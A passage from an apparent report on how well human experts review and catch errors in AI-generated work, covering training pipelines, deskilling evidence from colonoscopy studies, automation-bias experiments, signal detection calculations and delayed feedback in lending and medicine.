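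The evidence that medicine is still at the first stage is thinner. It comes from studies in which clinicians remained part of the workflow, which does not establish that they read carefully. Cao's *g* also measures whether evaluators can recognise human learning, not whether the work is correct. A sound brief written by an agent would pass a lawyer's check but still count as a low-learning product. The stages compare different fields at about the same time, so they do not show that medicine will follow publishing.

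### The missing junior loop

Junior professionals traditionally learn to review work by first doing that work themselves. A trainee who prepares a hundred credit memos beside a senior officer sees which figures the officer questions and which she ignores. Catalini and colleagues argue that agents will take over this routine work because they are cheaper, and that the training will disappear with it. They call the result the "missing junior loop."

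In the simplest version of their model, experience changes at the rate

*T*ₘ + *T*ₛ − *dS*

where *T*ₘ is the share of time people spend on routine work, *T*ₛ is the share they spend on simulated practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. If nothing else changes, *S* settles at (*T*ₘ + *T*ₛ)/*d*.

If experience fades by 10% a year, and people spend half their time on routine work and none on simulated practice, *S* settles at 5. If agents then reduce routine work to a fifth of people's time, *S* eventually falls to 2, and at unchanged pay every check costs two and a half times as much. The fall is slow, however, with *S* still at about 3.8 after five years and 3.1 after ten. A firm that stopped training juniors could save money for years before it noticed a shortage of reviewers. Cao, who calls the same process "pipeline compression", warns that stable checking today may hide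 it.

Firms might stop training juniors if AI agents can do the juniors' work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) offers a reason, using an economic model in which each person is first a novice and then an expert. Novices accept low wages to work beside skilled experts because what they learn will raise their later earnings. Their labour is all they can offer in exchange for this training, so an expert has less reason to take on a novice if an agent can do the same work.

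Some hours of routine work surely teach more than others, but the simple equation gives them all equal weight. A junior lawyer learns little from her thousandth hour of sorting emails, and she might learn more if an agent did the sorting while she watched a negotiation. How much training a profession loses therefore depends on which tasks it automates and what its juniors do instead.

### The codifier's curse

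Senior experts help to automate work by checking it, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. For example, a credit officer might read an agent's memo and remove the one-off sale of a building from the borrower's profits. The bank's software records the memo before and after her correction, whether or not the bank has asked for her consent or pays her for the record. Several hundred such corrections make useful training data for the next agent.

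In the model, recorded knowledge grows partly through research and partly in proportion to the hours experts spend steering and checking agents. Each doubling of this knowledge halves the cost of an agent. An officer who refused to let the bank record her judgements would gain little, because an officer elsewhere could supply similar ones. Each expert is therefore better off accepting the pay, even though experts as a group might be better off refusing it.

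The curse is stronger the more of an expert's judgement the software captures. The record includes the officer's removal of the building sale, but it may not include her reason, and it probably omits the problems she looked for and did not find. Much of her knowledge is tacit, meaning that she can use it but has not put it into words or cannot fully do so. The same records can also help human reviewers. Catalini and colleagues argue that archives of past failures and outcomes let people settle doubts sooner, which lowers the cost of verification.

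The curse could relieve the shortage that the missing junior loop creates if recorded judgements taught agents to review credit memos as well as experts do, because the bank would then need fewer experts. But Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it checks and so accept the same plausible mistake. In that case, the bank would believe it had solved the problem and stop paying the experts who could show that it had not.

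### Evidence from junior hiring

Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, quotes Catalini as saying that "the ladder is breaking" and reports that employment among younger workers in AI-exposed roles has fallen by around 16%. Cao gives the same number, citing a 2025 Stanford working paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that Catalini and colleagues also cite, so the two figures are almost certainly the same finding. Cao describes the fall as relative, so it doesn't mean that 16% of the jobs were lost. Experienced workers' employment in the same occupations stayed stable, as one would expect if firms kept their reviewers and stopped training new ones.

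Cao adds that large technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023. Agents could do much less in 2024 than they can now, so other causes, such as a general slowdown in technology hiring, probably explain part of that drop. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) also warns of a weakening apprenticeship pipeline, mainly in software, but says that its findings do not separate junior roles from others. It argues that cash machines and office software left open wider routes into an occupation, whereas AI often takes over the entry-level work.

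None of these figures covers law, accounting or medicine separately, so they can't show whether the loop is breaking in the professions that most need expert reviewers. The risk probably differs among the three. American doctors must complete supervised training before they can practise independently, and accountants generally need supervised experience to become certified, but most US states license lawyers without requiring an apprenticeship. Law firms could therefore hire fewer juniors without immediately affecting who may practise. Hospitals would find that harder, but their residents could still miss the experience they need if they spent their training approving AI drafts.

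### What colonoscopy shows about skill loss

Doctors may also lose skills they already have, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

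In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

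But the centres also became busier after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, because they used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 examinations from before the introduction of AI and 1,382 from after it. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which might have dropped back towards the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

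Examinations with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had weakened doctors' unaided work. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the second-period rates, both with and without AI. After adjustment, the difference between AI-assisted examinations and those done before the tool arrived was not statistically significant, so the data are inconclusive.

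*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and called it an early signal. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

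| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors who worked without AI on some days were still using it on others. Mori took part in both studies, so the disagreement is not between opposing groups of researchers.

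The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase. This group had also been in the study for almost two years on average by then, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates held up over three years.

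Spotting a polyp is also very different from judging a legal argument or a loan, and none of these studies tested legal or financial judgment. The results for the less experienced doctors bear most directly on the missing junior loop. AI improved their work while they used it, but there was no clear sign that they had learned anything lasting from it (the odds ratio was 1.03, adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients).

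### Training reviewers faster

Catalini and colleagues think the shortage is avoidable. In their model, simulated practice builds experience just as routine work does, and AI could make good simulations cheap. A trainee loan officer could assess 500 closed loans and learn within a minute of each decision whether the borrower repaid. On the job, she might wait two years to find out. She could also see more frauds and unusual bankruptcies in a month than most officers see in a decade.

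However, old files can't show what would have happened to the loans that the bank refused, and they come from an economy that may have changed. If an hour of simulation teaches half as much as an hour of real work, each hour of work lost to automation takes two hours of simulation to replace. In the earlier example, agents cut routine work from half of people's time to a fifth. To keep *S* at 5, people would then have to spend three-fifths of their time on simulation, leaving only a fifth for checking agents' work.

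Catalini and colleagues argue that simulation can bring a person up to the edge of current knowledge but not beyond it, because agents could learn any task that people could simulate perfectly. That seems too strict as an objection to training. Airline pilots practise engine failures in good but imperfect simulators, and they still have to fly the aircraft. Reviewers may likewise learn a great deal from imperfect cases.

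There is little direct evidence that AI trains experts faster. Clark infers that language models are good at teaching from a study in which novices with access to them were about four times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. But the first group could use the models during the tasks. To show that these novices had learned something, the researchers would have had to retest them without the models, as the Norwegian trial did with its doctors.

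Someone also has to pay for this training. A junior who prepared real memos earned back part of the cost of her training, but a trainee who works through old files produces nothing the bank can sell. A bank that paid for her practice might also lose her to a competitor once she became a good reviewer. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to help make simulated practice widely available, and to impose enough liability on firms to give them a reason to pay for reviewers.

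## How many AI errors experts catch

A qualified reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong answer. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving experts AI output that contains known errors. Most experiments so far have tested doctors. In many of them, wrong AI advice made the doctors' work worse, but the size of the effect varies widely.

### Doctors with flawed advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2026) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources if they wished. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors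 in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had given them. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Those averages understate the harm from errors, because only half the cases contained them. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, physicians lost about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the others' scores, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per flawed case.

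Every participant in the trial had taken the AI training course, so the trial shows only that the course did not prevent the harm. Ashoo takes the trial as evidence that the training made no difference, but untrained physicians might have done worse.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that it is the ordinary effect of wrong information, and that a mistaken colleague or a false laboratory report could have done the same damage. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because all its advice came from an AI. It also had no group without advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the help that the control group got from correct ones.

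A better design would vary the advice and its label separately. Some physicians would get correct advice, some wrong advice and some none. The researchers would tell half of those advised that the advice came from an AI, and the other half that the same text came from a human specialist. If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points under either label, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If it lowered them by 14 points under the AI label and 6 under the human one, the 8-point difference would be automation bias.

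In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as either a person's or an AI's. A similar study would be needed for diagnosis. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison group without AI explanations. Among its 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations reduced accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. For novices, at least, most of the difference in accuracy between those given good and bad advice seems to come from the harm done by bad advice.

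A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch errors has a problem whether they overtrust AI in particular or any confident source equally. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, since a warning about AI would do little in the second case.

### How much experience helps

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger effect in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

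| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the product was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to clinics.

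In a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Ashoo summarises, junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o that contained hallucinations (false statements made up by the model). They caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and Ashoo warns against applying the result to experienced attending physicians.

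Experts probably catch fewer errors when an AI's output is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to outputs that are harder to corroborate. A citation that anyone can look up is therefore likely to get more scrutiny than a recommendation that takes an hour to reconstruct.

Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had an AI's assessment with those of doctors who did not, and found them barely distinguishable. Wholesale copying would probably have made the notes easier to tell apart. But doctors could have written similar notes without catching the AI's mistakes, and copying would be hard to detect if the AI wrote much as they did.

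### Seeing the AI's answer first

A reviewer who reads the agent's conclusion before forming her own may struggle to think of another. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 153 primary care doctors, who each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs. Half the groups made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's suggestion from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. Some doctors saw only the prediction and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

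The study counted doctors as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential doctors in most groups, including by 19 percentage points among those who saw written explanations. Final accuracy did not differ significantly depending on whether the AI's answer came first.

The sample was small for such fine comparisons. The 153 doctors were split into eight groups of about 19, so a rise of 19 percentage points represents about four people. The measure also doesn't distinguish deference from not knowing the answer. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. A doctor with that success rate who ignored the AI would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential.

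The same low baseline weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that expertise protected the doctors. Wrong suggestions hardly changed the doctors' final accuracy, but those who would have been wrong anyway had little accuracy to lose. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred more to the AI, is better evidence that expertise helps. Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

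Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This takes away much of the time saved, since the reviewer does the work first, and it is hardly practical for a 40-page brief. It may also backfire. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can strengthen a user's attachment to an initial mistaken view.

### Warning the reviewer

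An easier remedy is to tell the reviewer which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which again contained errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging those of three language models from different families.

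The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the gap in the first trial, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the trials used different models and participants. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark score from that of the traffic light.

The light works only if other models detect the mistake. They may detect planted errors more easily than errors that models make naturally, especially if all the models learned the same false information. A green light on a wrong answer could then make the physician less careful than no light would.

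### Lawyers, auditors and analysts

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in AI-written legal work and counted how many of them practising lawyers caught. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly and how well 206 law students read legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, but it did not measure whether they caught mistakes. AI-generated highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% without lowering the quality of their work, and one-sentence AI summaries made no difference.

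Nielsen and colleagues also review studies of judges who received computed risk scores for defendants. The judges often departed from the scores, and in Virginia they were more lenient than the scores suggested towards young defendants and less lenient towards Black defendants. So besides the danger of automation bias, professionals may also reject a machine's advice selectively, for bad reasons.

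Law Gazette (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's database held 1,598 court decisions involving AI hallucinations by 9 June 2026. These decisions involve mistakes that somebody noticed after they reached a court, and many of the mistakes came from people who represented themselves. Calculating a catch rate for lawyers would require excluding those people's cases and counting the mistakes that lawyers corrected before filing and those that nobody has found.

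Auditors have shown the opposite of automation bias. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors assessed a client's discount rate, the interest rate used to turn future income into a present value. A valuation specialist always told them, correctly, that the rate was aggressive. The researchers varied how heavily the specialist had relied on AI, and whether the auditors first wrote about their strongest or weakest skills. Gies Business (2026), reporting what appears to be the same research, says that auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good advice. They were in effect raising false alarms, which would look like vigilance in an experiment where all the advice was wrong.

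Other research related to finance does not show how many AI errors professionals catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had taken from companies' greenhouse gas reports. This resembles an analyst's routine work, but the paper does not identify the participants as professional analysts. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on whether using generative AI lowers auditors' motivation and then the quality of their judgment. Until such studies report catch rates for professionals, a law firm or bank has to use estimates from medicine or measure its own rates.

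### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory explains why a catch rate means little on its own. Suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each piece of work looks and flags it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Flawed work looks more suspicious on average than sound work, but some sound work looks more suspicious than some flawed work. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between her average suspicion of flawed work and of sound work, measured in standard deviations. A specialist has a higher *d*′ than a clerk.

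If sound work averages 0 and flawed work averages *d*′, and impressions in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then a reviewer with threshold *t* has

catch rate = Φ(*d*′ − *t*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*t*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering *t* catches more errors but flags more sound work. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error and be useless, so a trial needs to report both rates.

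Where she should set the threshold depends on how common errors are. Let *q* be the share of outputs with an error, *a* the cost of a false alarm and *m* the cost of a missed error. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

*t* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln[(1 − *q*)*a* / (*qm*)]

As *q* falls, the logarithm rises, which raises the threshold. The table shows the catch rate for a reviewer with *d*′ = 2 who always chooses the best threshold.

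| Outputs with an error | Errors caught, if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | Errors caught, if a miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 5% | 32% | 75% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% |

Her ability is the same in every row. When errors are rare, most of what looks slightly wrong is fine, so she reasonably lets it through and misses more of the real errors. Higher stakes lower her threshold for flagging, so she catches more errors but also flags more sound work. When 5% of outputs contain errors, she flags 0.7% of the sound work in the middle column and 9.3% in the last.

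Psychologists call this fall in detection the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People may stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and their attention may drift. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that "your brain will tune out" if nothing is ever wrong.

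An experiment for NASA shows how people can miss errors by a reliable machine. In *Automation*, Skitka describes 80 students who steered a simulated aircraft while watching for 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events. These students missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%. The other students, who had to notice all 100 events themselves, missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%.

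The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They also knew the aid was fallible and, on average, underestimated its reliability. Even so, when it gave a wrong instruction that accurate gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

These results suggest that the medical trials may overstate the share of errors that experts catch in practice. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in almost a quarter. A reviewer whose agent errs in 2% of its work will see far fewer errors. But she may know her patients or clients well and, unlike anyone in these trials, she can ask them questions.

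### What gets through

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 prescription renewals and 5% of them, or 50, contain an error. A reviewer who catches 16%, about the rate among the junior clinicians, finds eight and lets 42 escape. One who catches 80% finds 40 and lets ten escape. In general, *N* outputs with error rate *q* and catch rate *h* produce

escaped errors = *N* × *q* × (1 − *h*)

The first reviewer only reduces the number of faulty renewals that reach patients from 50 to 42, and each of those 42 now carries a prescriber's signature. To reduce the number to ten with the same reviewer, the clinic would need an agent that erred in 1.2% of renewals rather than 5%.

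The usefulness of the flags depends on how many are false alarms. If each reviewer also flags 10% of the 950 error-free renewals, that adds 95 false alarms. The better reviewer then flags 135 renewals, 30% of which have an error. The weaker reviewer flags 103, 8% of which have an error, so a colleague who handled those cases might soon start ignoring the flags.

Adding more weak reviewers is a poor solution. Two who each caught 16% of errors independently would together catch 29%, and it would take ten to catch more than 80%. These figures are optimistic because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors and may rely on each other. In a second experiment by Skitka, pairs of students who shared the monitoring made no fewer errors than students working alone.

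### Whether accountability makes reviewers check

Medicine, law and finance rely on sign-off partly in the belief that people check more carefully when they must answer for the result. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites the study as evidence that accountability improves performance, but found little research on how accountability works between people and machines.

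Results were less encouraging in *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which tested professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), also draws attention to whether people perceived themselves as accountable.

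The comparison between pilots who felt accountable and those who did not was made after the fact, so it can't show that feeling accountable made pilots check more. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Professional pilots already have a strong sense of responsibility, which an experimenter can do little to increase. The same may be true of a physician who has signed prescriptions for 20 years.

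Ordering people to check has even less effect. In Skitka's second experiment, which involved 144 students, those told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong ones. Those told they must verify them followed 3.31. A third group, which also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes, followed 2.59, and only this group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference, and nothing Skitka tried reduced the number of events students missed because the aid did not report them.

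For AI work, this suggests that a rule requiring review may become what *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* calls "ceremonial" unless reviewers know what kinds of mistakes to expect, and that omissions will be harder to prevent than false statements. Holding reviewers accountable mainly changes how hard they work and how readily they flag problems. A clerk who is held accountable may flag more renewals, but won't learn from this that a sudden fall in kidney function needs an explanation.

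None of these experiments put a licence or a livelihood at risk, and real penalties may well have a stronger effect.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

An employer can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to the work they check. Airports do this with X-ray screeners, using software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. A bank could do the same with credit memos.

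Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 genuine memos mixed with 50 that contain planted errors, and she catches 20 of the 50. Her estimated catch rate is 40%. If she also finds 12 genuine errors, there were probably about 30 (12/0.4), and she missed about 18. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 28% to 54%, so the number of genuine errors could be anywhere from about 22 to 43.

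The estimate depends on which errors are planted. Wrong dates are easy to plant and easy to find, but a bank that planted only those would learn little about whether its officers notice a doubtful business plan. Past errors that reviewers missed and that were discovered later are better ones to plant. The bank must also track the memos with planted errors and remove any that an officer approves before they reach a borrower. A hospital would need even stricter controls for prescriptions with planted errors.

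Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should make reviewers more alert. In this example, it raises the share of flawed memos from 3% to 7.6%. If the reviewer with *d*′ = 2 treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and cares as much about planted errors as real ones, her best threshold for flagging a memo falls and her catch rate rises from 66% to 82%. If the bank stops planting errors, it should expect her catch rate to fall again.

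## How slow feedback weakens oversight

When a bank plants an error in a credit memo, it can tell the reviewer the same day whether she caught it. If she misses a real error, she may not find out until the borrower defaults, thousands of memos later. Slow feedback therefore affects how good reviewers become, as well as how soon anyone notices the errors they missed.

### When experience makes a reviewer reliable

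In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, an admirer of it, agree on two conditions for trusting it. The work must have stable patterns, so that what the expert can see now is a good guide to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

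Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and an infected baby would soon show obvious symptoms. Traders who pick individual stocks do not meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. A trader may still feel as sure as a nurse, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

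Most professions have real expertise in some tasks but not in others. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed physicians, nurses and auditors both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it. An auditor may be good at judging what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals often get ample feedback on short-term tasks, while feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success at the short-term tasks can make them overconfident about the long-term judgements. A loan officer whose colleagues correct her within a day when she misreads a balance sheet may come to trust her sense of which businesses will survive, though she has hardly tested it.

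*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that important tasks in diagnosis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Some surely do. But the paper's further claim that these fields provide the kind of feedback expertise needs is too strong for tasks whose results take years to appear.

Prompt, plentiful feedback can also be misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes an early twentieth-century New York physician who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions were always correct because he was spreading the disease with his hands, so seeing more patients would have made him more confident without revealing his mistake.

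Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" if experience matches the situations in which people later use it, and "wicked" if the two differ systematically. Some cases may be missing from experience, the population may change, or the judgement may alter the outcome. A bank that uses an AI agent to assess borrowers could face all three problems. It never learns how the loans it refused would have turned out, it replaces the agent every few months, and it may cut the credit of borrowers the agent rates as risky, which could push some of them into default.

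### How long the truth takes

The waits in this table are rough, but they differ enough to matter.

| Error | What reveals it | Likely wait | Why it may never come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation in a brief | The judge or the other side looks up the case | Days or weeks | Nobody looks it up |
| Cancer missed at screening | Symptoms or a later mammogram | Months to years | The cancer never causes symptoms |
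| Badly drafted contract clause | A dispute that turns on the clause | Often years | The parties never fall out |
| Bad loan | Missed payments, then default | Months to years | The borrower refinances with another bank |

Even the fastest feedback arrives only if somebody checks the work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* describes conference submissions with invented citations that expert reviewers missed. The parties to a contract dispute may also settle before a court rules on what the clause means, which leaves the question unanswered.

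Faster feedback would not solve every problem in judging loans. Kahneman and Klein say that predicting defaults on personal loans relies on weak patterns, partly because few borrowers default, and they recommend algorithms over loan officers. They cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which mechanical prediction beat human judgement in 63, did about equally well in 65 and did worse in eight. An algorithm can detect weak clues and apply them consistently. But it needs fairly stable conditions and many similar past cases with known outcomes, so slow feedback hinders algorithms too.

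### What happens during the wait

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a week, 1% of them are flawed and pass review, and the truth about each one takes two years to arrive. Ten flawed outputs then go into use every week for 104 weeks, so about 1,040 are in use before the first outcomes return. In general, if *N* is the number of outputs a week, *e* the share that are escaped errors and *D* the delay in weeks,

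escaped errors before the first outcomes = *N* × *e* × *D*

With a delay of one week, there would be ten flawed outputs in use. If nothing changes, the total levels off at 1,040, because old errors then surface as fast as new ones enter. If an update at the start had raised the rate of escaped errors to 3%, the organisation would have 3,120 flawed outputs in use before it had any sign of trouble, and would have to search 104,000 outputs to find them. In practice some bad loans fail within months and give an earlier warning, but they may not resemble the ones that fail later.

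Reviewers learn little while they wait to find out whether they were right. If a bad loan takes two years to default, a reviewer who reads 50 outputs a week will have read 5,200 more by the time she hears about her first mistake. She probably won't remember why she approved the loan memo, and the borrower may have failed because of a recession that nobody could have predicted from the accounts. The bank could help her work out which habit to change by recording her reasons when she signs.

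The agent also changes while the bank waits for outcomes. If outcomes take two years and the bank replaces its model every three months, the model that wrote the first memos is eight versions old when their outcomes arrive. Whenever the delay is longer than a model's time in service, the bank never has final outcomes for the model it is using, however long it keeps records. Catalini and colleagues count delay as part of the cost of verifying a task, but spending more would not make the evidence current. The bank has to assume that the new model errs in much the same way as the old one, although the supplier has been trying to change how it behaves.

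### Outcomes that mislead

The outcomes that do arrive are often a biased sample. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases him.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes an AI system at a company that made very small loans. D'Amour, who was advising the company, could use repayment records to check the system's decisions when it would have refused applicants the loan officers had approved. He had no repayment records for applicants the officers had refused, so he could not check the cases where the system would have approved them.

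Suppose loan officers approve 700 of 1,000 applications, and 42 of those borrowers default, a rate of 6%. The bank then runs an agent on the same files. It also approves 700, of which the officers had approved 600 and refused 100. Of the 600, 30 defaulted, or 5%, so the agent looks better than the officers. But the other 100 applicants never received loans, so the agent's true rate could be anywhere from 4.3%, if none of them would have defaulted, to 18.6%, if all of them would have. The agent would have fewer defaults than the officers only if fewer than 12 of the 100 defaulted. The officers may have refused those applicants for good reasons that are not in the file, such as evasive answers in an interview.

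D'Amour gives a formula for the range of uncertainty. Let the cost of lending to someone who defaults be 1, and the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid be ℓ. For each disputed applicant, the agent's approval is either worse than the officer's refusal by 1 or better by ℓ. The width of the range, per application, is therefore

(1 + ℓ) × (share of applicants whom officers refused and the agent would approve)

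If ℓ is 0.2, the width is 1.2 × 0.1, or 0.12. Defaults on the loans the officers approved cost 0.042 per application, so the bank's uncertainty is nearly three times its total loss from bad loans.

A randomised trial can show whether an agent's advice leads loan officers to refuse fewer good borrowers, even though nobody can say which of the refused applicants were good. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers working alone and another 1,000 to officers who have the agent's advice. The officers working alone approve 700, of whom 658 repay, and the advised officers approve 720, of whom 680 repay. Because assignment was random, the two groups should contain about the same number of good borrowers, so the advised officers must have wrongly refused about 22 fewer. D'Amour credits the general result to Ben-Michael and colleagues. It assumes that a loan turns out the same way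 whoever approved it. It doesn't give an exact answer for an agent deciding alone, and the bank still has to wait for the loans to fall due.

A related problem in medicine, verification bias, arises when doctors do the definitive test mainly on patients whose first test looked abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people scanned for cancer.

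| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
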